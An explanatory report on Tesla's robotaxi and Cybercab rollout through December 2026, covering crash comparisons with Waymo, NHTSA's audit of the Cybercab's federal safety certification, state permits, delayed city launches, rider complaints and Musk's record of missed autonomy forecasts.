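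This comparison avoids several problems with the Tesla estimates. Airbag deployment is a clear criterion that excludes scraped curbs, which would otherwise inflate the robotaxi count. Limiting the comparison to local streets removes the effect of highways, and Waymo's cars had no monitors to prevent crashes. The main reservation is that Waymo's employees did the work, although other researchers can check the crashes against the federal reports. Also, 56.7 million miles is far too few to draw a conclusion about deaths.

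Tesla could publish the same kind of study, but it would need to give its driverless mileage by city and road type instead of one national total. It had only 2 million driverless miles by September, so its results for serious injuries would have been almost as uncertain as those for deaths.

### FSD (Supervised) as evidence

Tesla has far more miles from customers using FSD (Supervised), and says these customers have about one ninth as many major collisions as human drivers. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) complained of "serious statistical problems" in Tesla's safety figures. It also cited former Tesla employees who had labeled video from customers' cars and described seeing one car hit a concrete wall and others nearly hit children.

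Motorhead's counts from NHTSA data give some reason for concern. From January through September 2026, Teslas using driver assistance had 950 crashes in which airbags went off, about 170% more than a year earlier. FSD subscriptions rose by only 67%, but miles driven are the right comparison and may have grown faster. Tesla's finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said in April that customers were driving longer with the software. The share of FSD miles driven off highways also rose, from 36% to 42%. That shift explains little of the increase in crashes, since airbag crashes more than doubled on highways too.

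These figures are weak evidence about the robotaxis because customers were supervising the software. The public also knows less about these crashes than about the robotaxi crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more deadly US crashes in which Tesla had reported FSD or Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system, as engaged. The federal records were still redacted in November, six months after Tesla released its accounts of the robotaxi crashes. An engaged system didn't necessarily cause the crash, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it did while the records are redacted.

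### Poor visibility and school zones

Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating how FSD behaves in poor visibility. It opened the case after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency wanted to know whether the software detects when visibility is too poor for its cameras and responds safely.

The investigation covers customers' cars, but the robotaxis also rely on cameras alone. Their crash record through September is of limited use for judging how they drive late at night, because Tesla had an 11 p.m. curfew in Austin for a time and didn't begin operating around the clock in all its driverless cities until November 12.

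In October 2026, news emerged of an NHTSA inquiry into allegations that Tesla's robotaxis don't obey the lower speed limits in school zones. The inquiry is separate from the audit NHTSA opened in September into how Tesla certified the Cybercab.

Crash counts are a poor way to find this kind of fault, because a car can speed past a school every morning for months without hitting anyone. Speed matters when a child does run out, because a car braking from 35 miles an hour needs about three times as much distance to stop as one braking from 20. In January, a child ran out from behind an SUV in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, into the path of a Waymo traveling at 17 miles an hour. The car slowed to under 6 miles an hour before it hit the child, who was not seriously hurt.

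## Federal safety rules for a car without a steering wheel

Under the US system of self-certification, a carmaker can sell a new model without the government's prior approval. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), the carmaker certifies that its car meets them, and NHTSA can check afterwards. In the European Union, an authority has to approve the model first.

Federal law bars a company from selling a car or introducing it into interstate commerce unless the car meets all applicable standards, according to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026). Tesla can't avoid this rule by keeping the Cybercabs for its own taxi service. Zoox also runs its own taxis, and it still needed an exemption. Meeting the federal standards doesn't entitle a company to carry passengers without a driver, because the states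 largely decide whether to allow that.

Self-certification works smoothly for most new models because they resemble the cars the standards were written for. NHTSA investigates only the certifications it believes might break the rules, according to Condon (2026), in *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*.

### Standards written for a human driver

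The clearest conflict is over the brakes. Under FMVSS 135, which dates from 1995, the "service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control." These brakes slow the car in normal driving. The standard also requires a hand or foot control for the parking brake. The Cybercab's computer operates the brakes, and the car has no pedal. It would violate the service brake rule even if it stopped in half the distance the standard allows, because the rule specifies the type of control, not how well the car must brake.

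FMVSS 111 requires mirrors that let the driver see the road behind, but the Cybercab has no side mirrors. FMVSS 102 requires a display that shows the driver whether the car is in park, reverse, neutral or drive. Truck Driver News explains that the display is meant to prevent shifting mistakes, which Cybercab passengers cannot make.

NHTSA confirmed that no federal standard requires an accelerator pedal, according to Commercial Carrier Journal's *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*.

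Tesla can argue that a rule about what the driver must be able to see doesn't apply to a car without a driver. That argument is harder to make about the brake rule, because its sentence about the foot control doesn't mention a driver.

| Standard | What it requires for a human driver | Did NHTSA exempt Zoox from parts of it? | Change to the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | Gear display | No | Proposed in early 2026 |
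| 103 and 104 | Windshield defrosting, wiping and washing | Yes | Proposed in early 2026 |
| 108 | Turn signals that cancel as the steering wheel turns back | Yes | Not yet proposed in late June 2026 |
| 111 | Mirrors | Yes | Not yet proposed in late June 2026 |
| 135 | Brake pedal and parking brake control | Yes | Proposed on June 26, 2026 |

### Exemptions and the cap of 2,500

A company whose car can't meet a standard can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption. It has to show that it meets one of four legal grounds and that an exemption would serve the public interest. Zoox argued that following the standards would prevent it from selling a car at least as safe overall as one that met them. It asked to put up to 2,500 cars a year on the road for two years, the most the law allows on this ground.

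Zoox first tried the same approach as Tesla, certifying in July 2022 that its robotaxi, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met every standard. NHTSA investigated and identified several apparent violations in a December 2024 inspection report, according to Stocktwits' *US Regulator Grants Exemption For Zoox Vehicles To Be On Road* (2025). Zoox then applied for an exemption to demonstrate the cars, which NHTSA granted in August 2025, closing the investigation. In return, Zoox had to remove or cover every statement that its cars met all the standards, Just Auto reported.

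That exemption didn't let Zoox charge for rides. Zoox applied for a commercial exemption on August 22, 2025, and waited a little over 11 months for it. NHTSA (2026) exempted the company from parts of eight standards until July 31, 2028. Condon describes this as approval after a formal review, but NHTSA gave Zoox permission not to comply with those parts and never accepted Zoox's claim that the car complied.

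*NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, lists the main conditions of Zoox's permission. Zoox must have trained remote assistants available at all times and send NHTSA monthly reports on events such as lane departures and traffic citations. Its cars can't operate in adverse weather or carry unaccompanied children under eight. NHTSA can also order the whole fleet to stop if it finds an imminent danger.

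Tesla could probably accept most of those conditions, but the cap is far too low for its plans. The cap of 2,500 cars a year works out to about seven a day, and Tesla was registering about 18 Cybercabs a day in Texas this fall. At the Texas line's stated capacity of more than 125,000 a year, Tesla would reach the cap in about a week. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would raise the cap to 90,000, still below that capacity. Baker Donelson wrote after the July exemption that the efforts in Congress appeared to have stalled.

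### Moravy's one-word answer

When asked on X in April whether the 2,500 cap applied to the Cybercab, Moravy answered "No", according to Electrek's *Tesla confirms Cybercab production has started despite delays in unsupervised driving* (2026). Electrek explained that Tesla had designed the car to meet all existing standards, so it needed no exemption. Drone footage from the Texas factory showed Cybercabs that already had federal compliance stickers.

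Moravy was right if the car complies, because the cap applies only to exempted cars. But he didn't explain how a car without a brake pedal could meet the brake standard. The stickers show only that Tesla claims compliance, because Tesla puts them on the cars itself.

In 2022, NHTSA updated 13 standards for purpose-built driverless cars, but those standards cover how well a car protects people in a crash. The brake standard was still the old one. Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026) is therefore only partly right to attribute Tesla's position to "updated" standards that allow for such cars.

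Both outlets also listed Waymo among the companies that the cap holds back, but Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* notes that Waymo's current cars don't need this kind of permission. Keeping the human controls is the simplest way to avoid the dispute, though Waymo pays for parts that its software doesn't use. General Motors had hoped to omit those controls from its Origin robotaxi, but it ended the project in 2024, partly because it didn't know whether regulators would allow the design.

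### The federal audit

Tesla began paid Cybercab rides in Austin on September 3, 2026, and NHTSA opened an investigation, audit query AQ26002, the same day. NHTSA wrote in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) that it would examine the process and data behind Tesla's certification, including how far Tesla had relied on judging some standards "inapplicable". It estimated that the audit covered 1,000 cars. Texas had only 45 Cybercabs on its list that day, so the estimate must have included cars not yet registered there, and perhaps some not yet built.

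NHTSA announced the audit on September 4. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency supported automated vehicles but had "to ensure that all of our laws are followed", according to NHTSA. Tesla's shares fell nearly 6% that day. The audit may not have been the only reason, since *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (Stan, 2026) also mentions a disappointing update from Tesla about the car.

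On September 10, NHTSA sent Tesla a special order with 21 requests and required a company officer to swear that the answers were complete and accurate. Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* describes the main requests. NHTSA asked which standards Tesla had decided did not apply, and why. It asked for any evidence that the car violated a standard, even from tests that Tesla considered invalid. It also quoted the sentence about the foot control, reminded Tesla that no maker can certify compliance with it without a foot-operated brake, and asked how the Cybercab complied.

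In three of the requests, NHTSA asked whether a person could drive a Cybercab by attaching a temporary steering wheel and pedals, and whether Tesla had relied on such equipment to certify the car. Tesla had fitted some test cars with steering wheels and pedals, but there is no public evidence that it used them for certification.

These requests put Tesla in an awkward position whether or not it certified the car with a pedal. If it did, it has to explain why it could later remove the pedal, since federal law forbids manufacturers from disabling required safety equipment. If it didn't, it has to explain why the sentence about the foot control doesn't apply, or show that the car has a foot control that isn't publicly known.

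Tesla's answers were due on September 30. It asked for another eight weeks, and NHTSA gave it until October 30. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla responded, but the public version is a single sentence declaring the entire file confidential business information.

Tesla had also withheld its accounts of the robotaxi crashes for most of a year. Some secrecy is normal in these cases. Zoox asked NHTSA to keep parts of its exemption application confidential, though the public could read the rest. Tesla may have good reasons to hide test results or engineering drawings, but it is harder to see how competitors could exploit its interpretation of a published regulation. The public most needs that interpretation to judge the dispute.

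By early December, NHTSA had not announced any conclusion, and the audit had not stopped Tesla from starting Cybercab rides in Dallas or offering the car to private buyers.

### The proposed brake rule

NHTSA agrees with Tesla that a driverless car shouldn't need a brake pedal. On June 26, 2026, it proposed requiring pedals and parking brake controls only in cars that have manual driving controls. In other cars, an onboard system would have to operate the brakes, so a company couldn't rely on commands sent from outside the car.

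The required stopping distances would stay the same. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's summary, says that testers of a car without a brake pedal would measure from the moment the computer sends the electronic command, rather than from the moment someone applies force to a pedal. The brake warning light would also have to be visible from every seat, so that passengers could decide whether to use the car.

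The proposal doesn't address whether a driverless car brakes at the right moment. NHTSA is working separately on standards for how well such cars drive. A Cybercab could meet every current and proposed standard and still drive badly, though NHTSA can order a recall for a safety defect even when a car meets the standards. NHTSA also took no position on how a passenger should be able to stop the car, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), so it has not said whether a button like the one in the Cybercab's ceiling is good enough.

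NHTSA extended the comment period on the brake proposal to August 26. In September it said it had begun work on eight rule changes, including ones on lighting and mirrors, and hoped to finish them "in the coming months". It said the existing standards would remain in force until then.

If NHTSA adopts all these changes, Tesla should be able to certify new Cybercabs without relying on a disputed reading of the rules. The brake rule alone would not be enough, because the questions about mirrors and turn signals would remain. Transport Topics reported in June that it was unclear whether regulators planned to change any rules about steering wheels.

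New rules may not cover the cars Tesla has already built. NHTSA proposed that its changes to the wiper and defroster standards apply to vehicles made at least 180 days after it publishes the final rule. If it published a final brake rule on January 1, 2027, with the same delay, that rule would cover cars built from June 30. If Tesla kept registering 18 Cybercabs a day until then, the Texas list would include about 5,000 built under the old rule. NHTSA could avoid much of this problem by letting manufacturers use the new rule sooner.

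### Who has the better argument?

Tesla's answer is secret, so outsiders can only infer its argument. The law requires a car to meet only the standards that apply to it. A brake pedal lets a driver stop the car, and the Cybercab has no driver. NHTSA considers the pedal requirement pointless in such a car, and Crowell & Moring notes that a pedal could be dangerous because a passenger might press it by accident. In its proposal on wipers and defrosters, NHTSA wrote that these systems don't serve the same safety need without a human driver. Tesla could reasonably argue that it shouldn't have to install equipment that its regulator thinks would make the car no safer.

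On Tesla's July earnings call, Moravy also said the company had been "open and honest" with NHTSA about the Cybercab for years and called the agency a partner, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). He was careful not to claim that the two were "in lockstep". Such openness would make it harder to accuse Tesla of hiding a violation, though it wouldn't make the plan legal.

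The case against Tesla is that the brake standard requires a foot control and makes no exception for cars without drivers. NHTSA would have much less reason to change the standard if it already allowed such cars to omit the pedal. The agency could be amending it only for clarity, but it also told Tesla directly that a maker can't certify compliance without a foot-operated brake.

Tesla's reading would also make the cap almost meaningless. Congress allowed exemptions for unusual cars but limited their number. A maker would rarely need an exemption if it could decide for itself that a standard doesn't apply whenever its design makes the required part useless. Zoox would have spent years seeking permission it didn't need, and Tesla would gain an advantage by ignoring the procedure that Zoox followed.

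NHTSA has the better argument on the brake pedal. The pedal's uselessness is a good reason to change the rule, but the rule requires a pedal until the agency changes it. Tesla has a stronger case on the mirrors and displays, because those standards depend more on what a driver needs to see. That isn't enough, because a car that violates even one applicable standard can't lawfully be certified. Tesla's best hope is that its confidential file contains a technical solution or legal argument that outsiders haven't thought of.

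### How the dispute could end

If NHTSA accepts Tesla's certification, Tesla could build as many Cybercabs as it wants under the current rules, and other companies would presumably use the same argument. NHTSA would have to explain why it had changed its mind since it wrote about the foot control.

NHTSA could instead find that the car violates a standard and seek a recall. A recall normally requires the maker to repair or replace the car, or refund its price. Tesla can fix many faults with a software update, but not a missing pedal, and installing one would make little sense if NHTSA was about to drop the requirement. Tesla could also ask to be excused from the recall on the grounds that the violation has no real effect on safety, and NHTSA's own statements about pedals would support that argument. A recall would be easier to manage while Tesla owns nearly all the cars, which is one reason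 selling them to the public during the audit is risky.

Fines alone probably wouldn't deter Tesla. An order to stop selling or deploying the car would hurt the company far more. *Tesla Receives Special Order From NHTSA Concerning Autopilot Probe* (Dnistran, 2023) reports that, in an earlier investigation, NHTSA threatened Tesla with fines of up to $26,315 a day if it failed to answer a special order. The law also allows a separate fine for each car that violates a standard. At the same maximum of $26,315 per car, the 1,224 Cybercabs on the Texas list in early December would cost Tesla about $32 million. Each fine would almost equal the car's retail price, but the total is small for a company planning to build millions of them.

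Tesla could also apply for an exemption, as Zoox did. This has recently become easier because NHTSA now allows exemptions to cover cars built before it grants them. An exemption could therefore protect the existing fleet, but Tesla would have to accept the cap and probably conditions similar to Zoox's. Under those conditions, bad weather could shut down the Cybercab service, although Tesla's Model Ys could keep running. Tesla would presumably also have to remove the Cybercabs' compliance stickers.

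The most likely outcome may be that the rules change before NHTSA has to decide. The agency issued its report finding apparent violations about 29 months after Zoox's certification. At the same pace, a report on Tesla would arrive in early 2029, long after NHTSA hopes to finish the new standards. Tesla could then certify new cars under those standards and seek an exemption or a settlement for the old ones.

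Axios called Tesla's strategy a game of chicken, a bet that its reading of the current rules would hold up or that Washington would change them first. The bet looks reasonable because the administration wants more driverless cars on the road. But if the new rules are late, every Cybercab Tesla builds in the meantime adds to the number it might have to recall.

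## How the service opened in new cities and states

Even if the Cybercab meets the federal standards, Tesla needs a state's permission to carry passengers without a driver. Each launch also requires a tested service area, enough cars, places to charge and clean them, remote staff to help cars that get stuck, and a way for police and firefighters to reach the company. Tesla had driverless service in three Texas cities in April 2026 and in eight cities in Texas and Florida by early December.

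### Permission from the state

Texas requires a company to get a statewide authorization and keep its driverless cars on a state list. Kothari writes in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that Texas and Florida have fewer regulatory obstacles than other states, so Tesla can add cars and expand its service areas there faster. That probably explains why all eight cities with driverless service are in those two states.

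Nevada has a longer process. Tesla received a testing permit from the state's motor vehicle department in September 2025. To charge for rides, it also needed approval from the Nevada Transportation Authority, which regulates passenger transport. IT之家's *特斯拉申请内华达州Robotaxi运营许可* (2026) reported on June 9 that Tesla had applied to run up to 5,000 robotaxis in its first 12 months in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas.

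The commissioners unanimously approved Tesla's application on August 20, along with those of Waymo and a third company, Aviari, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). They allowed Tesla the 5,000 cars it had asked for and the other two companies 1,000 each. A day earlier, Popa (2026), in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*, had reported a limit of ten cars, which the vote superseded, and a top speed of 45 miles an hour. The officials' announcement doesn't mention a speed limit, but it also doesn't list all the operating conditions.

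After the approval, Tesla still had to wait for the permit, which the state issues only once its staff have checked that the company meets the conditions. These include vehicle inspections, insurance, filed fares and a 24-hour emergency contact for first responders. Tesla then has 120 days to begin service. It needs separate permission from the county to serve the airport. The state must also approve any change to the service area in advance, so Tesla can't expand in Las Vegas as freely as it has in Austin.

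Tesla also obtained a testing permit in Arizona in 2025. Its service had not opened there by June 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, and it still had not opened in early December. The reason for the delay is less clear than in Nevada.

### Why the Bay Area cars still have drivers

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) controls the testing and deployment of automated cars on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) controls whether companies may carry passengers in them. A company needs a deployment permit from both agencies to sell driverless rides. The CPUC grants its permit only to companies that already have one from the DMV, according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

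| Permit | Agency | What it allows | Does Tesla hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter-party carrier | CPUC | Paid rides in an ordinary car with a human driver | Yes |
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | Road tests, without fares | Yes, since 2014 |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Road tests without a safety driver | No |
| Deployment | DMV | Use on public roads beyond testing | No |
| Pilot, with or without a driver | CPUC | Free passenger rides in an automated car | No |
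| Deployment, with or without a driver | CPUC | Paid passenger rides in an automated car | No |

In July 2025, Musk told investors that Tesla was "getting the regulatory permission to launch in the Bay Area". The same week, the two agencies said Tesla had not applied for any of the permits it lacked (Fuentes, Pena and Behle, *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*, 2025). Tesla opened the service on July 30 under its charter permit, which covers only conventional cars with human drivers.

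Nearly a year later, representatives of both agencies told Bloomberg that Tesla still hadn't taken the steps required for driverless rides. In August 2026, the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* did not list Tesla.

In a November 2025 email to the CPUC obtained by Bloomberg, Tesla lawyer Casey Blaine wrote that the company's Bay Area cars use driver-assistance software "not designed to operate without the presence and monitoring of a human driver". Pat Tsen, a senior CPUC official, said in March 2026 that Tesla "is not operating an autonomous vehicle service", according to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026). Customers still book these rides in the same Robotaxi app as the driverless ones in Texas.

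Electrek reported that this classification also exempts the service from the CPUC's reporting rules for automated vehicles, which Waymo and Zoox have to follow.

Tesla uses drivers in California partly because of the state's rules, as Kothari says, and partly because it hasn't applied for the permits that would let it operate without drivers. In NDTV's *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has advised the California DMV, said of the state and Tesla that the "regulators are ready, and they are not".

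Tesla has also done very little of the testing California requires. It reported no autonomous test miles in the state in 2025 and only 562 since 2016, according to CBT News. All permit holders combined drove more than 9 million test miles in the 12 months to November 2025 (California DMV, 2026, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California*). Under rules the DMV approved in April 2026, a maker of ordinary-sized cars must drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, then submit a structured argument that its cars and operations are safe (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*).

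The mileage is a small obstacle, since twenty cars driving 200 miles a day would finish each stage in less than two weeks. Tesla may be more reluctant to publish test data or defend its safety case before regulators, or it may prefer to focus on states where it can grow sooner. The process is slow even for a willing company. Waymo needed seven approvals and logged more than 13 million test miles, according to The Star's *Tesla to roll out human-driven chauffeur service in Bay Area* (2025).

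### Depots, remote staff and the police

In April, Musk said Tesla was running its robotaxis from existing charging stations and service centers but would eventually need dedicated sites. Local planning documents show where it intends to build them, but plans for a facility such as a car wash do not guarantee an opening date.

Tesla plans to spend more than $2 million adding charging stations and a "robocar" wash to a service center in Austin. It has also filed plans for a Cybercab wash in Las Vegas and for at least two private charging stations near Phoenix, in Chandler and Mesa. In Irving, between Dallas and Fort Worth, it wants a 35,000-square-foot hub where workers would clean and check each car every day.

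Tesla has remote staff in Austin and the Bay Area, according to Insurance Journal. Because they don't have to be in the same city as the cars, Tesla can start service in a new city without a new control room, but somebody still has to be close enough to collect a broken car.

Police need to know whom to contact about a robotaxi and who is responsible for its traffic violations. Cathie Wood, an investor and longtime Musk supporter, called her robotaxi ride in June "remarkable" but said the car had received a $75 ticket, which went to Tesla. Since July 1, 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance." The manufacturer must respond within 72 hours and support training for first responders, according to Inside Global Tech. Tesla's cars in the Bay Area have a legal driver, so an officer can presumably ticket that person instead.

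### Launches and missed dates

| Metropolitan area | Opened | In the car at opening | Latest service area (square miles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | June 22, 2025 | Safety monitor | 689 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | July 30, 2025 | Driver | 1,096 |
| Dallas | April 18, 2026 | No staff | 150 |
| Houston | April 18, 2026 | No staff | 254 |
| Miami | July 3, 2026 | No staff | 59 |
| Orlando | July 21, 2026 | No staff | 26 |
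| Tampa | July 21, 2026 | No staff | 24 |
| Fort Worth | November 2, 2026 | No staff | 144 |
| San Antonio | November 9, 2026 | No staff | 274 |
| Las Vegas | Not open; state approval August 20, 2026 | – | – |
| Phoenix | Not open; announced | – | – |
| Jacksonville | Not open; announced | – | – |

Tesla said in its shareholder letter for the last quarter of 2025 that it planned to open the service in seven new areas in the first half of 2026: Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas. It was still preparing the last five when it published its April letter.

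The service did not open in any of those five cities by June 30. It opened three days late in Miami and three weeks late in Orlando and Tampa, delays that hardly matter for a service like this. It still had not opened in Phoenix or Las Vegas in early December, more than five months after that date.

Nevada was not solely responsible for Tesla's delay in Las Vegas, because Tesla was still waiting for approval of its application three weeks before the deadline. But the state approved three companies at the same meeting, so applying earlier might not have gotten Tesla an earlier decision.

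After Orlando and Tampa, Tesla opened no new city for more than three months. It then added Fort Worth and San Antonio within a week of each other. Neither city was among the seven, and both are in Texas, where Tesla already had permission, so the launches expanded the service without bringing it into another state. Tesla had opened no more cities by December 4.

The driverless service areas total about 1,620 square miles, 93% of them in Texas. Austin accounts for more than two fifths of the total. Tesla expanded the Austin area from about 272 square miles earlier in 2026 to 443 in November and 689 in early December, adding Round Rock and other northern suburbs, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026). The Houston service area has grown roughly tenfold since its launch.

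These areas overstate how much of a city passengers can use. Tesla enthusiasts found they couldn't book rides everywhere on the new Austin map. Schock (2026) gives the same warning about San Antonio in *Tesla Robotaxi startet in San Antonio*. The map there was Tesla's largest opening-day map, covering 274 square miles and about a million residents.

In Austin, too, driverless cars were limited to part of the service area for months. Tesla let them cover all of it only in early June, and even then it wasn't clear whether every car was running without a safety monitor.

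### The Cybercab joins the service

Tesla began paid Cybercab rides in Austin on September 3. The app assigns customers a Cybercab or a Model Y based on availability and the number of passengers, according to Xinhua's *Tesla launches driverless Cybercab service in U.S. Austin* (2026). Tesla executives said fares would vary with demand and promised "a first-class experience at coach price".

Mixing Cybercabs with Model Ys lets Tesla introduce the Cybercab gradually. If a Cybercab is unavailable, a Model Y can take the passengers. But a group of three can't use the nearest car if it is a Cybercab, which has only two seats, so larger groups may wait longer as the share of Cybercabs grows.

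Dallas became the second Cybercab city on November 19, when Tesla added the Cybercab to its existing Model Y robotaxi service there, as it had in Austin. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla plans to do the same in Miami on December 10. The other five driverless cities had only Model Ys in early December.

Tesla also extended the service's hours. In Dallas, service initially stopped from 2 a.m. to 6 a.m., and Fort Worth's first rides began at 6 a.m. on November 2 (IT之家, 2026, *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启*). On November 12, Tesla moved all eight driverless cities to 24-hour service. Passengers can now get a ride home from a late shift or a bar, and each car can earn fares for more hours. But Tesla can no longer clean and charge the whole fleet during a nightly closure, so it has to take cars out of service in turns.

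### What riders found

Most of the first passengers in Austin in June 2025 were invited promoters of Tesla, who paid $4.20 a trip. A photograph of Tesla's control room showed a count of 112 rides on the first day. Fortune (2025) reported that the service started about two hours late and that riders described long waits and distant pickup points. Dan Ives, a Wedbush analyst who took two rides, called them "comfortable" and "safe". Other passengers posted videos of cars entering the wrong lane or letting people out in intersections.

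Invited fans are a poor sample of riders, so tests by reporters who booked rides like any other customer are more useful. Reuters reporters tested the service in Dallas and Houston the month after it opened and encountered long waits, distant drop-offs and times when no car was available (Reuters, *Tesla's robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times*, 2026).

One woman trying the service in Houston on a weeknight got a single ride. On her second attempt, the app offered the same car, 13 minutes away, and then canceled. She found no other car in the next 30 minutes and took an Uber, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Robotaxi Wait Times Are Longer Than The Rides Themselves*. On another trip, a robotaxi failed four times to make a left turn opposite a freeway off-ramp.

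The long waits in Houston are what one would expect from so few cars. If free cars are scattered at random, the average straight-line distance from a passenger to the nearest one is roughly

$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{d}}$$

where *d* is the number of free cars per square mile. With two free cars in Houston's original 24 square miles, the nearest would be about 1.7 miles away. With one of them busy, the distance would be about 2.4 miles, and with both busy there would be no car at all. Halving the distance takes four times as many free cars, so Tesla can make waits longer by enlarging a map faster than it adds cars.

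A Bloomberg reporter tested the Austin service in the weeks before June 11 and waited up to 30 minutes for a car. At times the app showed a message about high demand and didn't accept bookings. Three of the ten rides had a human monitor in the front seat. One driverless car arrived at a Tesla showroom but wouldn't start the trip, and a remote employee could only suggest hailing another, which was 13 minutes away.

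The car also had trouble stopping in the right place. On a trip to a coffee shop, it let the reporter out in an alley, where it briefly blocked a truck. It later came back for the reporter on a different street, out of view. Another customer wrote on X that a robotaxi had dropped him a quarter of a mile from his destination, even with a monitor aboard. He said that as he walked the rest of the way, he saw a Waymo drop off a passenger there.

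A drop-off far from the destination is a nuisance for most passengers, but it can make the service useless for someone who can't walk far or has heavy luggage. A human driver can fix the problem by listening to the passenger, while a driverless car's software has to identify which entrance people use and where the car may legally stop.

Smith, the law professor, told Bloomberg in June that the Texas service was mostly a publicity move. Tesla had 59 cars registered in the state then and 1,958 by December 4, so his point about the tiny scale no longer holds, though his doubts about the software's reliability may still be valid.

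Reviews of the Cybercab this fall included some of the same complaints. The Verge called its ride "welcomely smooth" but criticized the long wait, the awkward drop-off spot and the car's hesitant driving. CNBC reported that passengers had complained about waits, wrong drop-off points and trouble with the doors. Tesla has registered many more cars in Texas since the Cybercab's launch, which may have shortened waits but won't fix the problems with doors and drop-offs.

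## Musk's autonomy targets and what became of them

In April 2026, Musk hoped that Tesla would offer driverless rides in a "dozen or so" states by the end of the year. In early December, it had driverless service in two. Musk has been giving dates for self-driving Teslas since 2013, so this goal can be compared with a long record of earlier ones.

### The record since 2013

Between September 2013 and January 2024, Musk made at least two dozen dated forecasts about self-driving. Only two came even partly true, and both involved systems that drivers had to supervise. Tesla released Autopilot for highways in October 2015, and in November 2022 it opened the test version of FSD to every North American owner who had paid for it.

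Musk's early forecasts were mostly for two or three years ahead. In December 2015, he expected "complete autonomy" in about two years, and in May 2017 he said a driver would be able to sleep at the wheel in about two years. From 2019, he usually said autonomy would arrive that year or the next. The table lists the main forecasts, two of which Tesla made in writing.

| Date | Forecast | Deadline | Outcome |
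|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | Every new Tesla "will have the hardware needed for full self-driving capability" | Immediate | Wrong, as Musk's April 2026 answer on Hardware 3 implies |
| April 2019 | "next year for sure, we'll have over a million robotaxis on the road" | End of 2020 | None by then; the first carried passengers in June 2025 |
| April 2025 | "millions of Teslas operating autonomously" | Second half of 2026 | 1,958 cars registered for driverless use in Texas on December 4 |
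| July 2025 | Service for "probably half the population of the U.S." | End of 2025 | Two metropolitan areas, with staff in the cars |
| October 2025 | 8 to 10 metropolitan areas (paraphrase) | End of 2025 | The same two |
| January 2026 | "somewhere between a quarter and half of the United States" | End of 2026 | Two states by December 4 |
| January 2026 | Seven more metropolitan areas | June 30, 2026 | Two on time, three in July, two still not open |
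| April 2026 | "a dozen or so states" | End of 2026 | Two states by December 4 |

The 2016 statement was about equipment already in the cars. Those cars had an older computer than Hardware 3, and Musk now says even Hardware 3 can't support unsupervised driving.

The forecasts of a million robotaxis and of "millions of Teslas" both relied on customers' cars. In 2019, Musk planned to turn those cars into robotaxis with a software update, so Tesla would not have had to build a million taxis. Tesla had 1.7 million paying FSD users worldwide in December 2026, according to 凤凰网's *一文看懂2026特斯拉股东大会* (2026), a Chinese account of the annual meeting. Even if Tesla had let all of them stop supervising at once, there would have been fewer than two million unsupervised users.

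Musk has done better with dates a few months away. In January 2025 he said that paid rides in unsupervised cars would start in Austin that June. The rides started on time, but each car carried a monitor. Tesla also started Cybercab production in the month he had named, and began sending version 15 to owners before the end of 2026, as he had hoped. Tesla largely controlled the timing of these steps, whereas most of his failed forecasts depended on when its software would be reliable enough to drive alone.

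### How large was the April reduction?

Musk stated his robotaxi goals in terms of people in July 2025, metropolitan areas in October 2025 and states in April 2026. The next table converts these goals to population using the Census Bureau's estimates for 2024. It includes everyone in each state or metropolitan area, so it overstates how many people the goals would reach, because a robotaxi service area covers only part of a state or metropolitan area.

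| Goal | Deadline | Number of states | Share of US population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the population (July 2025) | End of 2025 | At least 9 | 50% |
| 8 to 10 metropolitan areas (October 2025) | End of 2025 | About 5 | At most 26% |
| A quarter to half of the country (January 2026) | End of 2026 | 13 to 25 | 25% to 50% |
| A dozen states (April 2026) | End of 2026 | 12 | 4% to 59% |
| Reached by December 4, 2026 | – | 2 | 16% |

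The range for a dozen states is wide because Musk didn't say which states he meant. The 12 largest have 59% of the US population, and the 12 smallest have 4%.

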